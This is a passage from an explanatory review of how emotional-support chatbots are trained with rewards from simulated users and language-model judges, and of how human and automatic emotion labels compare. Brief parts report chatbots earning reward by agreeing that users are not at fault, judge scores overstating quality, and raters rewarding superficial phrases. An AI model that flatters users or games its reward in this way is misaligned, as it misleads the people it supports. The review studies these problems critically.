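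Some good replies only help later, as when a question leads the user to open up two turns afterwards. MICA therefore combines the immediate reward with the sum of the rewards that follow, counting later ones slightly less. It compares that sum with the sums at the same turn in other sampled conversations from the same starting point, because early turns differ systematically from late ones.

The method raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 15.7 to 58.2 on EMPA, a benchmark that scores long support conversations in the same three dimensions. A standard method that added up the same rewards over the whole conversation reached 28.2, so identifying which turns helped made a large difference. Gains were small on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence (54.5 to 55.8), and EmoBench, a test of emotional understanding (51.5% to 54.2%).

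Zhang and colleagues also repeated the training with three different language models as judge, to check whether their results depended on that choice. The EMPA scores for any given chatbot differed by at most 2.7 points, so it is unlikely that the chatbot had just learned one judge's quirks. All three judges could still make the same mistakes, and the same model played the user throughout. Zhang and colleagues describe the need for such detailed feedback as a key limitation, because it is hard to get in many real settings.

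### Criteria that change as the conversation unfolds

MICA tracks changing needs but always measures them by the same scheme. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the standard for a good reply should change too. A person may want reassurance at first, then help making sense of what happened, then advice.

Their system, CARE, writes a new rubric, or list of marking criteria, at every turn. A small language model reads the conversation so far, divides the weight among the same three kinds of empathy, and writes specific criteria for each. For a parent who saw a son's withdrawal as their own failure, it gave affective empathy the most weight, at 45%. For someone with a leaking pipe and an unhelpful brother, it gave 45% to proactive empathy. Another language model marks the chatbot's possible replies against the criteria,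 and the weighted average of the marks is the reward.

The rubric writer learned in two stages. It first imitated about 1,500 rubrics from a larger language model. Huang and colleagues then trained it on 2,800 pairs of replies that people had compared, rewarding rubrics that gave the preferred reply a higher mark. After the first stage, its rubrics favoured the reply people preferred in 47.6% of 166 new pairs, and after the second in 59.4%. (The rest were ties or favoured the other reply.)

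That modest improvement greatly raised the chatbot's score on SentientBench, the benchmark on which RLVER had scored 79.2. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, a chatbot trained with the first-stage rubrics scored 28.2, while one trained with the final rubrics scored 91.4. Using a fixed list of six criteria instead of changing them lowered the score to 41.6. So the most successful of these automatic rewards depends a good deal on human labels.

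### What other judges and people make of the results

Huang and colleagues also ran the test missing from RLVER, using three newer language models to judge several chatbots, all built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In this comparison, MICA is their own reproduction, and CARE is the version built on RLVER's training method.

| Benchmark and judge | Untrained | RLVER | MICA | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentientBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1 | 46.5 | 79.0 | 91.4 |
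| SentientBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6 | 53.1 | 83.5 | 98.9 |
| SentientBench, GPT-5.5 | 31.9 | 65.0 | 82.5 | 96.5 |
| EQBench3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 42.5 | 44.2 | 51.5 | 55.9 |
| EQBench3, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4 | 44.0 | 51.9 | 59.6 |
| EQBench3, GPT-5.5 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 35.1 | 37.7 |
| EMPA, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.4 | 26.1 | 52.1 | 95.8 |
| EMPA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0 | 14.7 | 28.1 | 83.5 |
| EMPA, GPT-5.5 | 23.0 | 19.2 | 25.4 | 38.4 |

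RLVER's gain on SentientBench is still 33 to 46 points when the judge is changed, so the chatbot learned more than how to score well with DeepSeek-V3. But the gain almost disappears on EQBench3, which uses role-play and the analysis of transcripts, and on EMPA it appears only when a newer DeepSeek model is the judge. RLVER seems to have taught the chatbot to do well in one kind of simulated conversation, without making it much better at emotional support as other benchmarks define it.

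MICA and CARE transfer better, though the size of their gains depends heavily on which model judges the test. MICA improves EMPA scores by about 37 points when DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the judge and by 2 when GPT-5.5 is. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that changing the judge used in training made little difference.

Huang and colleagues then had fifteen annotators with a background in psychology each read 30 conversations and choose the best of three anonymous replies. Excluding ties, the annotators chose CARE's reply 51.5% of the time, RLVER's 24.6% and MICA's 23.9%. The language model judges had scored MICA above RLVER in every row of the table, often by a wide margin, but the annotators chose the two about equally often. They saw only one reply from each chatbot, and MICA may be better at steering a long conversation, which a single reply would not show. Even so, a large gap in judges'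 scores may not mean a large gap in quality. The choices did not include the untrained model that RLVER and MICA started from, so the comparison does not show whether people would prefer either one to it.

### Which classifier faults remain

A language model that follows the conversation removes the fault in the "Great, thanks" example. It also isn't limited to a fixed list of emotions, and a simulated user can react to any reply the chatbot tries, even one that isn't in any stored conversation. The reward doesn't have to favour cheerful text either. In 66 of RLVER's 500 training scenarios, the character wants guidance in reflecting on the incident, and in another 66 the character wants a critical analysis of the problems behind it. A chatbot that only comforted these characters should lose points.

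The gap between a reader's impression and a person's feelings remains, but it is easier to overlook. A simulated user's mood is whatever number the language model writes down, so that number can hardly be wrong for the simulated user. It can still be wrong for a real person in the same situation, and no amount of simulated conversation will expose the error. In one of RLVER's sample conversations, the chatbot promises a user who is preparing a work presentation that it will "be right there, clapping the loudest", and the simulated user replies that this kind of support means a lot. Wang and colleagues had told the chatbot to talk like a friend, so the promise fits the role, but a person who knew they were talking to a program might find it absurd.

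Someone still has to decide what the score should reward. In another 66 of the training scenarios, a character wants the chatbot to agree that they are not at fault, and the chatbot earns its reward by agreeing. A poor choice can also leave the user with less practical help, as with the task chatbot described earlier, which completed fewer tasks when the simulated user's emotion was its only reward.

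Better scores don't necessarily mean that the chatbot has learned to follow the user's feelings. In *Can You Break RLVER?*, S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026) tested RLVER chatbots on simulated users who manipulate, escalate or demand unconditional agreement. Although it had trained on more cooperative users, the best chatbot achieved a final score of 0.963, compared with 0.761 for an untrained model of the same size, and none of its conversations collapsed. But when S K and colleagues measured how well each chatbot tracked the user's emotional state, separately from how much it improved that state, they found no significant difference between the two.

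## The case for human labels

Supporters of human labels argue that people will decide whether a chatbot responds well to feelings, so an automatic score is useful only to the extent that it matches human judgement. Some developers conclude that people should supply the labels for training. Others accept automatic labels for training but want them checked against human judgement.

### Human choices against a sentiment classifier

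Ziegler and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained one language model using rewards from a classifier trained on Amazon reviews, and another using rewards from a model trained on about 5,000 human choices. For each choice, a hired rater read a short book excerpt with four possible continuations, each about a sentence long, and picked the most "positive and happy" one.

Three raters compared the two approaches on each of 1,024 new excerpts. The majority preferred the model trained on human choices to the one trained on the classifier for 77% of excerpts. The human-trained model also beat the original model, which had neither kind of training, on 88% of excerpts. Using 20,000 human choices instead of 5,000 made almost no difference, so the training didn't need very many human labels.

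The comparison favoured the human-trained model in two ways. Its judges came from the same pool of raters whose choices it had learned from. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous", because a model can learn the quirks of its raters. The classifier had also been trained on product reviews, and happy passages in novels don't read much like positive reviews. A classifier trained on fiction would have been a stronger baseline. So the result shows that a few thousand human judgements of the relevant kind of text can beat a ready-made classifier trained on a different kind.

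People can also label qualities for which a developer may find no ready-made classifier. When Ziegler and colleagues repeated the procedure with raters choosing the most "vividly descriptive" continuation, the resulting model beat the original 86% to 14%.

### How closely automatic labels match people's

How closely a model's labels match human ones depends a lot on the emotion. In *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues (2026) gave four open language models lines of dialogue along with everything said before them, and compared the models' labels with those of the datasets' annotators, who were outside readers or viewers. The table shows results for two of the models on MELD (dialogue from *Friends*) and DailyDialog (everyday conversations). The F1 score combines the share of a model's "fear" labels that are right with the share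 of fearful lines it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

| Emotion | LLaMA-70B, MELD | GPT-OSS-120B, MELD | LLaMA-70B, DailyDialog | GPT-OSS-120B, DailyDialog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Joy | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Surprise | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Anger | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Sadness | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Disgust | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
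| Fear | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

Part of the problem is that some emotions are rare. About 83% of DailyDialog's lines are neutral, so if a model mistakes even a small share of them for fear, its false alarms will outnumber the lines that are fearful. But the low scores for sadness and fear are still a concern for anyone building a chatbot for emotional support, and an average can hide them. For example, LLaMA-70B's average score on DailyDialog was 0.75 when weighted by how common each emotion is.

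Classifiers also lose accuracy on text unlike their training data. Öhman and Koufakou (2026), in *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, compared classifiers trained on three datasets, all labelled by outside readers: GoEmotions, XED (film subtitles) and BRIGHTER (social media posts). On the subtitles, the classifier trained on GoEmotions had an average F1 of 0.36 across five emotions, while one trained on subtitles reached 0.56. Classifiers can also apply the same label differently. On the same 2,765 posts, the BRIGHTER classifier flagged 71% for fear and the GoEmotions classifier flagged 8%. The two ranked the posts in nearly the same order, so they differed mostly in how much fear a post needed to be flagged.

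Ready-made classifiers did especially badly on *Chiaroscuro for Emotions* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 sentences that tests whether a model can identify the emotions of two people. Three classifiers trained on GoEmotions-style labels scored between 11.8 and 29.0 out of 100 against human labels, 36 to 54 points below the average for large language models. The classifiers were at a disadvantage because they had not been trained to separate one person's feelings from another's.

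People also write differently to a machine. For *EmoWOZ*, Feng, Lubis and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers label about 83,600 user messages from conversations about things like hotel and train bookings. In most of the conversations a person played the assistant, but in 996 the user was talking to a chatbot. Messages to the chatbot were about half as long, and 35% of them expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 1% of messages to a person. A classifier trained on the conversations between people had an F1 of 0.08 for detecting dissatisfaction with the chatbot, compared with 0.76 for one trained on the chatbot conversations.

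Annoyed users often just repeat or correct themselves. In one example, an assistant asks when a user would like to arrive, and the user replies, "I just mentioned that I would like to leave by 9:15 please." The human labellers marked this as dissatisfied, but all five classifiers that Feng and colleagues tested labelled it as neutral. Classifiers do generally improve when they can see the conversation, though. For dissatisfaction, a classifier that read single messages had an F1 of 0.35, while one that also read the earlier turns reached 0.62.

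There is less evidence about very short messages, although chatbot users send a lot of them. Ben Khalifa and colleagues found that models made fewer errors on lines of fewer than five words than on lines with negations or exclamation marks, which they got wrong about 45–50% of the time in DailyDialog. But the two studies of group bias described below left out the shortest posts, probably including any as short as "Great, thanks", because they contain too little text to classify reliably.

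Sarcasm is even harder to test, because a reader who misses it doesn't notice the mistake. Li and colleagues give the example "I love morning classes", which could express joy or annoyance. They don't report how often readers misread such sentences.

Larger language models can use context, but they can agree with each other and still differ from people. In *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (2026), three language models and three human annotators, who were outside readers, judged the emotion in 1,350 passages. The models' majority vote matched the humans' for 58.1% of passages. For angry passages, all three models agreed 86% of the time, but their majority vote matched the humans' only 59% of the time.

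More recent models also agree with one another fairly well. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash label 705 messages from people seeking emotional support, and each pair of models chose the same label for 65–70% of the messages. The study used this agreement to validate its labels. The agreement is some evidence that the labels are right, but the comparison included no human labels, so all three models could be misreading messages in the same way.

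### Groups whose emotions are misread

Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, found that classifiers made more errors on posts by men than on posts by women. They used 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a site where people tag each post with their own mood, and checked the classifiers' labels against those tags. Labelling a post tagged "lonely" as positive, for example, counted as an error. They tested positive and negative posts separately, and the error rate was higher for men in all 18 comparisons. The language models they tested showed the same pattern, although privacy rules kept the researchers from testing the larger commercial ones.

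Human readers also misidentified men's emotions more often than women's. Smirnov and colleagues analysed 1,001 short descriptions of events that had made the writers feel a given emotion. Five annotators per description tried to identify the emotion without being told the writer's gender. They were wrong 27.8% of the time for men's descriptions and 23.6% for women's. Classifiers may therefore get part of their bias from human labels, and collecting more labels from the same kinds of annotators wouldn't necessarily remove it.

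In other cases, labels from the right annotators can expose a classifier's bias. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) studied tweets from Los Angeles, some of them written in African American Vernacular English. Outside readers provided the reference labels, but for tweets with many features of the dialect, the study used only labels from African American annotators who speak it. Among tweets labelled as free of anger, SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, detected anger in 60% of the dialect tweets and 25% of the others. GPT-4o-mini's rate of false anger was 2.8 times as high on the dialect tweets, and it missed joy four times as often.

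Profanity seems to be one reason, since it influenced the models and the annotators who didn't speak the dialect more than it influenced those who did. For anger, joy and disgust, the models also agreed more with the annotators who didn't speak the dialect. If Dorn and colleagues had used only those annotators as the standard, the models would have looked better than they were. The exact figures are uncertain because only three annotators spoke the dialect, and about a quarter of the dialect tweets had a label from just one of them.

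### How much people agree with each other

An obvious reply is that people don't agree on emotions either. Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, because raw agreement can be high by chance. If most messages are neutral, two annotators who label at random but choose "neutral" most of the time will often match. Fleiss' kappa, which works for more than two annotators, is

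κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where P is how often two annotators' labels match and Pₑ is how often they would match by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

In EmoWOZ, for example, all three workers agreed on 72.1% of messages, and two of the three agreed on another 26.4%. When only two workers agree, one of the three possible pairs matches, so the observed agreement P is 0.721 + 0.264/3, or about 0.81. About 70% of the messages are neutral, which makes the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, roughly 0.52. Kappa is then 0.29/0.48, or about 0.60.

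Kappa was 0.611 for conversations between people and 0.465 for conversations with the chatbot. Feng and colleagues explain that people express emotion less openly to a machine that won't react to it, so the workers often had to infer emotion from repetitions and misunderstandings. This is a problem for supporters of human labels, because chatbot developers most need labels for conversations with a machine.

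But a low kappa doesn't always mean poor labels. In *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (2026), a study of how QAnon radicalisation damages relationships, a GPT-based labeller and a human rater agreed about sadness in 90 of 100 posts, but kappa was only 0.26. Sadness was present in 96% of the posts, so chance alone would have produced about 87% agreement, which left little room for agreement above chance.

Ben Khalifa and colleagues tested how often people agree on the emotions in the kind of dialogue they had given to language models. Four new annotators labelled 200 lines from each of four datasets, and the researchers counted the original label as a fifth opinion. Average kappa between pairs ranged from 0.14 to 0.43. At least four of the five labels matched on only 35% of lines, most of them neutral. Fear and disgust, on which the models did worst, were also among the emotions people disagreed about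 most. Many of the models' apparent errors may therefore be reasonable readings of ambiguous lines.

One proposal is to ask a language model to judge whether each label is plausible in context, instead of requiring one right answer. This is a fairer way to assess labels for ambiguous lines, but plausibility is a weak test. In the emoji-labelling project described earlier, people accepted many labels they would not have chosen.

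GoEmotions, which many classifiers are trained on, has a similar problem. Demszky and colleagues report that at least two raters agreed on a label for 94% of comments, but three or more agreed for only 31%. They told raters to choose "neutral" when they weren't sure any emotion was present, so the neutral category probably mixes calm comments with ones whose emotion was hard to judge.

Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 label the same comments. For about 61% of the training examples, GPT-4 and the human raters had no label in common. They also showed 59 new evaluators 990 texts from three datasets, all of which GPT-4 and human raters had labelled differently, without saying which labels came from GPT-4. The evaluators preferred GPT-4's labels 62% of the time overall and 66.4% of the time for GoEmotions.

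That is a serious problem for anyone who assumes human labels are correct. A model that disagrees with GoEmotions may be wrong, or it may have labelled the comment better. Niu and colleagues suspect that people make more mistakes when they have to choose from a long list of emotions. But the new evaluators often disagreed with each other too. When three of them felt confident about a text, all three preferred the same source only 40.5% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. They generally preferred GPT-4's labels, but their votes don't establish which label is right for a particular comment.

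### Annotators' own preferences and the writer's view

Zhang and colleagues, the Echo-N1 team, object that annotators drift towards their own preferences. This is plausible, since nobody can fully take on another person's point of view. But the team still relied on people, both to check Gemini's work and to produce dialogue. They had pairs of annotators chat with each other over four or five days, because they thought synthetic dialogue lacked human nuance. Their objection is therefore to using strangers' taste as the reward, and it doesn't rule out having people write examples or report their own preferences.

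A hired annotator may do worse than a language model at recovering what the writer meant. Li and colleagues compared both with the labels that 123 people gave to their own social media posts. The language models had an average F1 of 0.40. Annotators of the same age group, gender and race as the writer scored 0.32, and those who differed from the writer on at least two of these scored 0.28. The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. On grief, sadness and curiosity, annotators who resembled the writer did about as well as the models, or better.

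Machines had sometimes outperformed untrained listeners even before language models. *Emotion Classification* (Eskimez, Imade and colleagues, 2016) used recordings of actors reading dates and times in different emotional tones. The right answer was the emotion the actor had been asked to portray. A classifier identified it 72.9% of the time, and 138 crowd workers did so 60.4% of the time. The workers were about as accurate when they were confident (60.6%) as when they were unsure (59.6%). Acted speech differs greatly from a conversation with a chatbot, but the result is a reason to be wary of keeping only the labels that annotators feel sure about.

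The gap between writers and readers exists even when readers have a conversation to read. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) asked participants in customer service chats to report their own emotions, and three outside annotators labelled the same messages. Average agreement between the annotators and the participants was about 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

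According to *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026), models trained on observers' emotion labels for speech do worse when tested against the speaker's own report. The models' predictions came much closer to those reports when the content seemed personally significant to the speaker. Observers' labels may therefore be more useful for a conversation about a bereavement than for small talk.

### What human labels can certify

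A human label is good evidence of how a particular group of people reads a message or which reply they prefer, given certain instructions and a certain amount of context. When Ziegler and colleagues chose the happiest of four continuations, they agreed with each other about 60% of the time but with their hired raters only 38% of the time, even though the raters had written instructions and example comparisons. Random guessing would have given 25%.

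Raters can also reward something the developer didn't want. Ziegler and colleagues used the same method to train a model to summarise Reddit posts, and raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. But most of the sentences in the summaries were copied straight from the posts. Copying kept the summaries accurate, and the instructions didn't forbid it. The researchers suspected that raters had checked for copying as a quick way to judge accuracy. A rater of emotional support might similarly treat a phrase like "that sounds really hard" as a quick sign of empathy. Training on human judgement therefore doesn't remove the risk of over-optimisation.

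Human labels are more dependable for some judgements than for others. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated replies in emotional support conversations. Measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, their agreement was 0.80 on how far a reply soothed the user, 0.69 on how far it reframed the problem, and only 0.40 on how far it endorsed the user's view. Language model judges reached 0.63–0.72 against the experts' average. A developer could reasonably let a model do most of the rating for soothing, but would need to get the experts to agree on what counts as endorsement before letting a model rate it.

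Checking automatic labels usually takes far fewer human labels than training a chatbot does. Öhman and Koufakou found that about 50 labelled examples were nearly enough to correct the probabilities of classifiers they had moved to film subtitles. Rare emotions needed more examples, because a small sample may not contain any of them. Some faults remained however many labels they used. For example, adjusting scores up or down can't fix a disagreement between classifiers about which texts express surprise. A classifier trained on subtitles ranked the sentence "My eye is black, my head hurts, but I'm happy, I won" high for surprise, while one trained on BRIGHTER ranked it near the bottom.

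A model can also make human labelling faster. Niu and colleagues had GPT-4 remove unlikely emotions from a list of 30 before annotators saw it. This cut the time per comment from 25 seconds to 17, and the shorter lists still included about 90% of the labels that other annotators had chosen from the full list. The missing 10% matters because an annotator can't tick an emotion that GPT-4 has wrongly removed.

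None of this proves what a user felt. The user's own report is the best evidence, though it is imperfect too. Li and colleagues found some self-labels that looked wrong, such as "neutral" on posts that seemed full of emotion, but kept them in the data because nobody else could check them.

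## Whether labelling errors average out in training

Zhou and colleagues trained the Emotional Chatting Machine on labels they knew to be noisy. The common defence of this, that mistakes cancel out in a dataset of millions, is often true when the labels are used to train another classifier but mostly false when they are used to teach a chatbot to write replies with a requested emotion. The chatbot learns the classifier's mistakes from its training examples, even though no reward at this stage pushes it to seek them out.

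### Why a classifier can be better than its training labels

Suppose there are 1,000 similar complaints about a cancelled train, and readers would call all of them angry. An error-prone labelling program with six categories marks 600 of them "angry" and puts 80 in each of the other five categories. A new classifier trained on these labels learns to give "angry" a probability of 60% for such complaints and each other label 8%. If it has to choose one label, it chooses "angry", which is right every time, although 40% of its training labels were wrong. Having more complaints helps because with only five, another label could be the most common by chance.

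Hussien and colleagues found that having more labels could make up for lower label quality in their Arabic tweets. On a test set of 405 hand-labelled tweets, classifiers trained on the emoji labels did better in almost every setting than the same kinds of classifier trained on 1,620 hand-labelled tweets.

Language models can tolerate random errors too, up to a point. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports an experiment that randomly switched positive and negative labels on Yelp reviews. With 20% of labels switched, GPT-2's accuracy fell only from 91.3% to 90.7%. With 40% switched, it fell to 75.5%, and the accuracy of another small model, Qwen2-0.5B, fell from 94.4% to 57.7%. With only two possible labels, a 40% error rate means the right label leads the wrong one by just 60 to 40, so a model needs more examples to identify it reliably.

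### Why a chatbot reproduces the errors

A classifier predicts the most common label for a text, which filters out wrong labels that are less common. A chatbot trained with conditioning labels generates text from a label, without this filtering. When someone asks it for an angry reply, it produces the kinds of reply that were labelled "angry" in training, including the wrongly labelled ones, in roughly the proportions in which they occurred.

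Write y for the emotion people would see in a reply and ŷ for the classifier's label. The developer wants the chatbot to learn P(reply | message, y = c), which is how people reply to a message when they express emotion c. The training data teaches it P(reply | message, ŷ = c) instead. A perfect learner would only write replies that the classifier calls c, so it would score 100% with that classifier. People would agree with the label only as often as the classifier's "c" labels are right. This share is the classifier's precision:

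precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of replies that really express the emotion, r is the share of those that the classifier detects, and f is the share of all other replies that it wrongly flags.

For example, suppose 5% of 100,000 replies are angry. The classifier catches 60% of the 5,000 angry replies, which is 3,000, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 95,000, which is 4,750. Only 39% of its 7,750 "angry" labels are right, although its overall accuracy in telling angry replies from the rest is 93%, which sounds good. Ten times as many replies would give 30,000 correct "angry" labels and 47,500 wrong ones, and the chatbot would learn the same mixture more exactly.

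The classifier's score would also be misleading. A chatbot whose "angry" replies were all really angry would score about 60%, because the classifier misses 40% of angry replies, while the chatbot that had learned the classifier's errors would score 100%.

Thekumparampil, Khetan and colleagues (2018) make the same point about image generators in *Robustness of Conditional GANs to Noisy Labels*. With standard training on wrongly labelled images, the best possible generator learns the corrupted version of each category, so some of the images it produces are from a different category than the one requested.

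Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, compared how wrong labels affect classifying and generating images. They replaced some labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with random wrong ones, and trained for longer so that every model saw the same number of correct examples. A separate classifier then checked whether the generated images matched the requested category. The last column below shows roughly the match rate expected under the precision argument, calculated by multiplying the share of correct labels by 94.1%, the match rate with no wrong labels.

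| Wrong labels in training | Classifier's accuracy | Generated images that match the request | Match predicted from precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.3% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| 9% | 95.1% | 84.2% | 85.5% |
| 23% | 90.2% | 69.9% | 72.4% |
| 33% | 89.2% | 57.9% | 62.7% |
| 50% | 85.4% | 40.6% | 47.0% |

The generator did slightly worse than predicted at every level of error. The quality of its images hardly changed, but they showed the wrong thing. For a classifier trained on the much larger ImageNet, with 1.28 million images, having half the labels wrong reduced accuracy only from 73.8% to 71.1% with the same amount of training.

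Chatbots are language models, which Peng and Jin call "remarkably resilient". They replaced half of the words that GPT-2 was learning to predict with random ones, and its average error on clean text, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the right word, rose only from 2.87 to 3.59. This means the right word got about half its previous probability, as one would expect if the model had learned that half of all words are random. The other half of the probability does little harm because it is spread over about 50,000 words. A chatbot's wrongly labelled replies, however, are fluent sentences with intact words and corrupted labels, as in the image experiment. The user's message should keep the chatbot's replies on topic, but it can't correct what the model learns "angry" to mean.

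Labelling errors can still average out when a chatbot favours its most probable words, as many do, instead of sampling words in proportion to their probability. If the really angry replies resemble each other and the wrongly labelled ones have little in common, the most probable "angry" reply may well be angry, even when only 39% of the labels are right. But if the wrongly labelled replies share a stock phrase, the chatbot may produce that phrase instead.

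### Rare emotions

Precision depends heavily on how common an emotion is. In *DailyDialog* (2017), a hand-labelled set of everyday conversations, 1,022 utterances (0.99%) expressed anger and 353 (0.34%) expressed disgust. The next table applies the classifier from the example to emotions this rare, and includes a stricter threshold at which it catches only 30% of the replies that express the emotion but wrongly flags only 0.5% of the rest.

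| Share of replies with the emotion | Correct labels, original threshold | Correct labels, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39% | 76% |
| 1% | 11% | 38% |
| 0.34% | 4% | 17% |

How often an emotion label is wrong depends on how common that emotion is among replies to similar messages. Angry replies to happy posts are presumably rarer than angry replies in general, so a larger proportion of the "angry" labels on them will be wrong. This may be partly why the Emotional Chatting Machine did poorly when asked for an angry reply to a happy post.

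Removing a rare category from the list doesn't solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues left out fear and surprise, which made up 1.5% and 4.4% of their hand-labelled sentences. The millions of unlabelled replies presumably still included some that expressed fear or surprise, and the classifier had to give those another label.

Few developers report precision for each emotion. *Emotion Eliciting Machine* (2021), a chatbot project that used 55.5 million three-message exchanges from Reddit, checked its classifier by hand on the conversations it was labelling and found it 71% accurate. This is better evidence than a test on another dataset, but a classifier can reach 71% mostly by getting the common emotions right. Reading 100 of the replies labelled "angry" would show that label's precision to within about 10 percentage points.

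### Errors that repeat

The cancelled-train example assumed that errors were random. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) defines random error as variation that doesn't consistently push labels in one direction, for example because a text is ambiguous or an annotator is inconsistent. Systematic error is consistent and predictable, as when a model always misclassifies a certain topic or does worse on a certain group's way of writing.

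A pretrained classifier makes many systematic errors, because it applies the same learned associations to every text. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020), a paper about a chatbot built to talk with the public, describes an emotion classifier that associated "tiger" with "terrified", even in the sentence "I like tigers." Adding more cheerful sentences about tigers would not average out this error, because the classifier would mislabel nearly all of them.

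Peng and Jin also tested systematic errors on image classifiers, giving all the mislabelled images in a category the same wrong label. With a third of labels wrong, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88.0%, close to the 89.2% with random errors. With half of them wrong, it fell to 40.7%, compared with 85.4% with random errors. When a third are wrong, the right label is still twice as common as the wrong one, but when half are wrong, the two are equally common. An emotion classifier with a modest overall error rate can still give one kind of sentence the same wrong label far more often than the right one. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites an earlier finding that BERT, a language model widely used for classification, withstands artificial label errors but does much worse with realistic ones that depend on the text.

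Systematic errors also determine what a chatbot's wrong replies look like. A chatbot trained on that classifier's labels might talk happily about tigers when asked to sound terrified. A more serious case is the classifier described earlier that labelled harmless tweets in African American Vernacular English as angry. A chatbot trained on its labels could learn to use the dialect when asked to sound angry. Random errors could lower precision by the same amount without teaching the chatbot this stereotype.

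Large language models make systematic errors too. *Beyond Reflection* (2026), a study of Japanese text-based counselling, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label what counsellors were doing in each message. Its overall agreement with human annotators was substantial, but its errors were concentrated in certain labels. In *Chiaroscuro for Emotions*, GPT-5.5 identified 96% of the characters who felt relief, but only 42% of its "relief" labels were right. It recognised only 20% of the joyful characters and 36% of the grateful ones, and usually labelled the others as relieved. These scenes deliberately avoid emotion words, so ordinary replies may be easier to label. Still, if a chatbot learned from labels like these, many of its "relieved" replies would sound joyful or grateful, which is a milder fault than sounding cheerful when asked to sound angry.

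### Filters, soft labels and corrections

The simplest remedy is to keep only the labels that the classifier is most confident about, as Welivita and colleagues did when they chose their million subtitle dialogues. In the worked example, the stricter threshold raises precision from 39% to 76%, but it cuts the number of replies labelled "angry" from 7,750 to 1,975, and the number of those that are really angry from 3,000 to 1,500. The angry replies that remain will tend to be blatant. The filter will probably keep "This is an absolute disgrace!" and drop "Fine. Do what you like," so the chatbot may learn only the most obvious kind of anger. The filter also keeps the classifier's confident errors, which a strong association between "tiger" and "terrified" could easily produce.

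Another kind of filter picks out examples that the model is slow to learn during training. *MANTRA* (2025) applies one to models that summarise computer code or classify the purpose of code changes. Wrongly labelled examples took longer to learn, and the filter separated them from the rest. With 15% of labels wrong, two of the five models lost less than 3% of their performance, and the weakest one regained more than half of what it had lost. The researchers had added these errors themselves. A mistake that follows a simple rule may be as easy to learn as a correct label, so the filter could miss it.

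A developer can also keep the classifier's uncertainty by training on soft labels, which record a probability for each emotion. A reply with a 40% chance of being angry then counts as a weak example of anger. The emoji mixtures that Jin and colleagues trained on are soft labels. They performed slightly better than single labels, with an average F1 of 0.326 against 0.307, but the researchers didn't ask people to compare replies from the two versions. Soft labels depend on accurate probabilities. If a classifier gives "I like tigers" a 95% chance of being terrified, the soft label is nearly as bad as a hard one.

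Researchers can use a small set of human labels to estimate the classifier's error rates and correct its totals. In the worked example, they would find that the classifier flags 60% of angry replies and 5% of the rest. If it flags 7.75% of a new batch, the true share of angry replies, p, satisfies 0.6p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.0775, so p is 5%. This correction recovers the share of angry replies but doesn't identify which replies are angry.

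Thekumparampil and colleagues built this kind of correction into training. Their system randomly changes the category requested for each generated image, at the classifier's error rates, then compares the result with the wrongly labelled real images. The two sets match only if the generated images belong to the categories originally requested. For the chatbot, this would mean aiming for "angry" replies that the classifier flags 60% of the time, rather than 100%.

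They proved that if the two sets are close after the labels have been corrupted, the generated images are also close to the correctly labelled real ones. This second gap can be larger than the first by a factor that depends on the error rates. In the worked example, the factor is about 2.5 with the original threshold and 5.7 with the stricter one. The stricter threshold gives cleaner labels but makes this correction less reliable, because the classifier misses so many angry replies.

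The proof assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true category, and a classifier that reacts to keywords breaks that assumption. *Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a method that estimates this chance separately for each image. The method improved the match between generated images and requested categories even on standard datasets without added errors, which suggests that those datasets already contained some wrong labels.

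Catch rates are also hard to measure for rare emotions. A random sample of 1,000 replies would contain about 50 angry ones, enough to estimate the 60% catch rate only to within about 14 percentage points. At the rate found in DailyDialog, it would contain three or four that expressed disgust. A developer would have to search for more examples, and searching with the classifier would leave out the ones it fails to detect.

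Human and machine labels can also go into the same training set. *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025) proposes using a language model's labels to adjust human labels or to add training examples, rather than to replace people. It aims to measure empathy in what people write, so it doesn't test how mixing labels would affect a chatbot's replies.

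### What better labels do to the output

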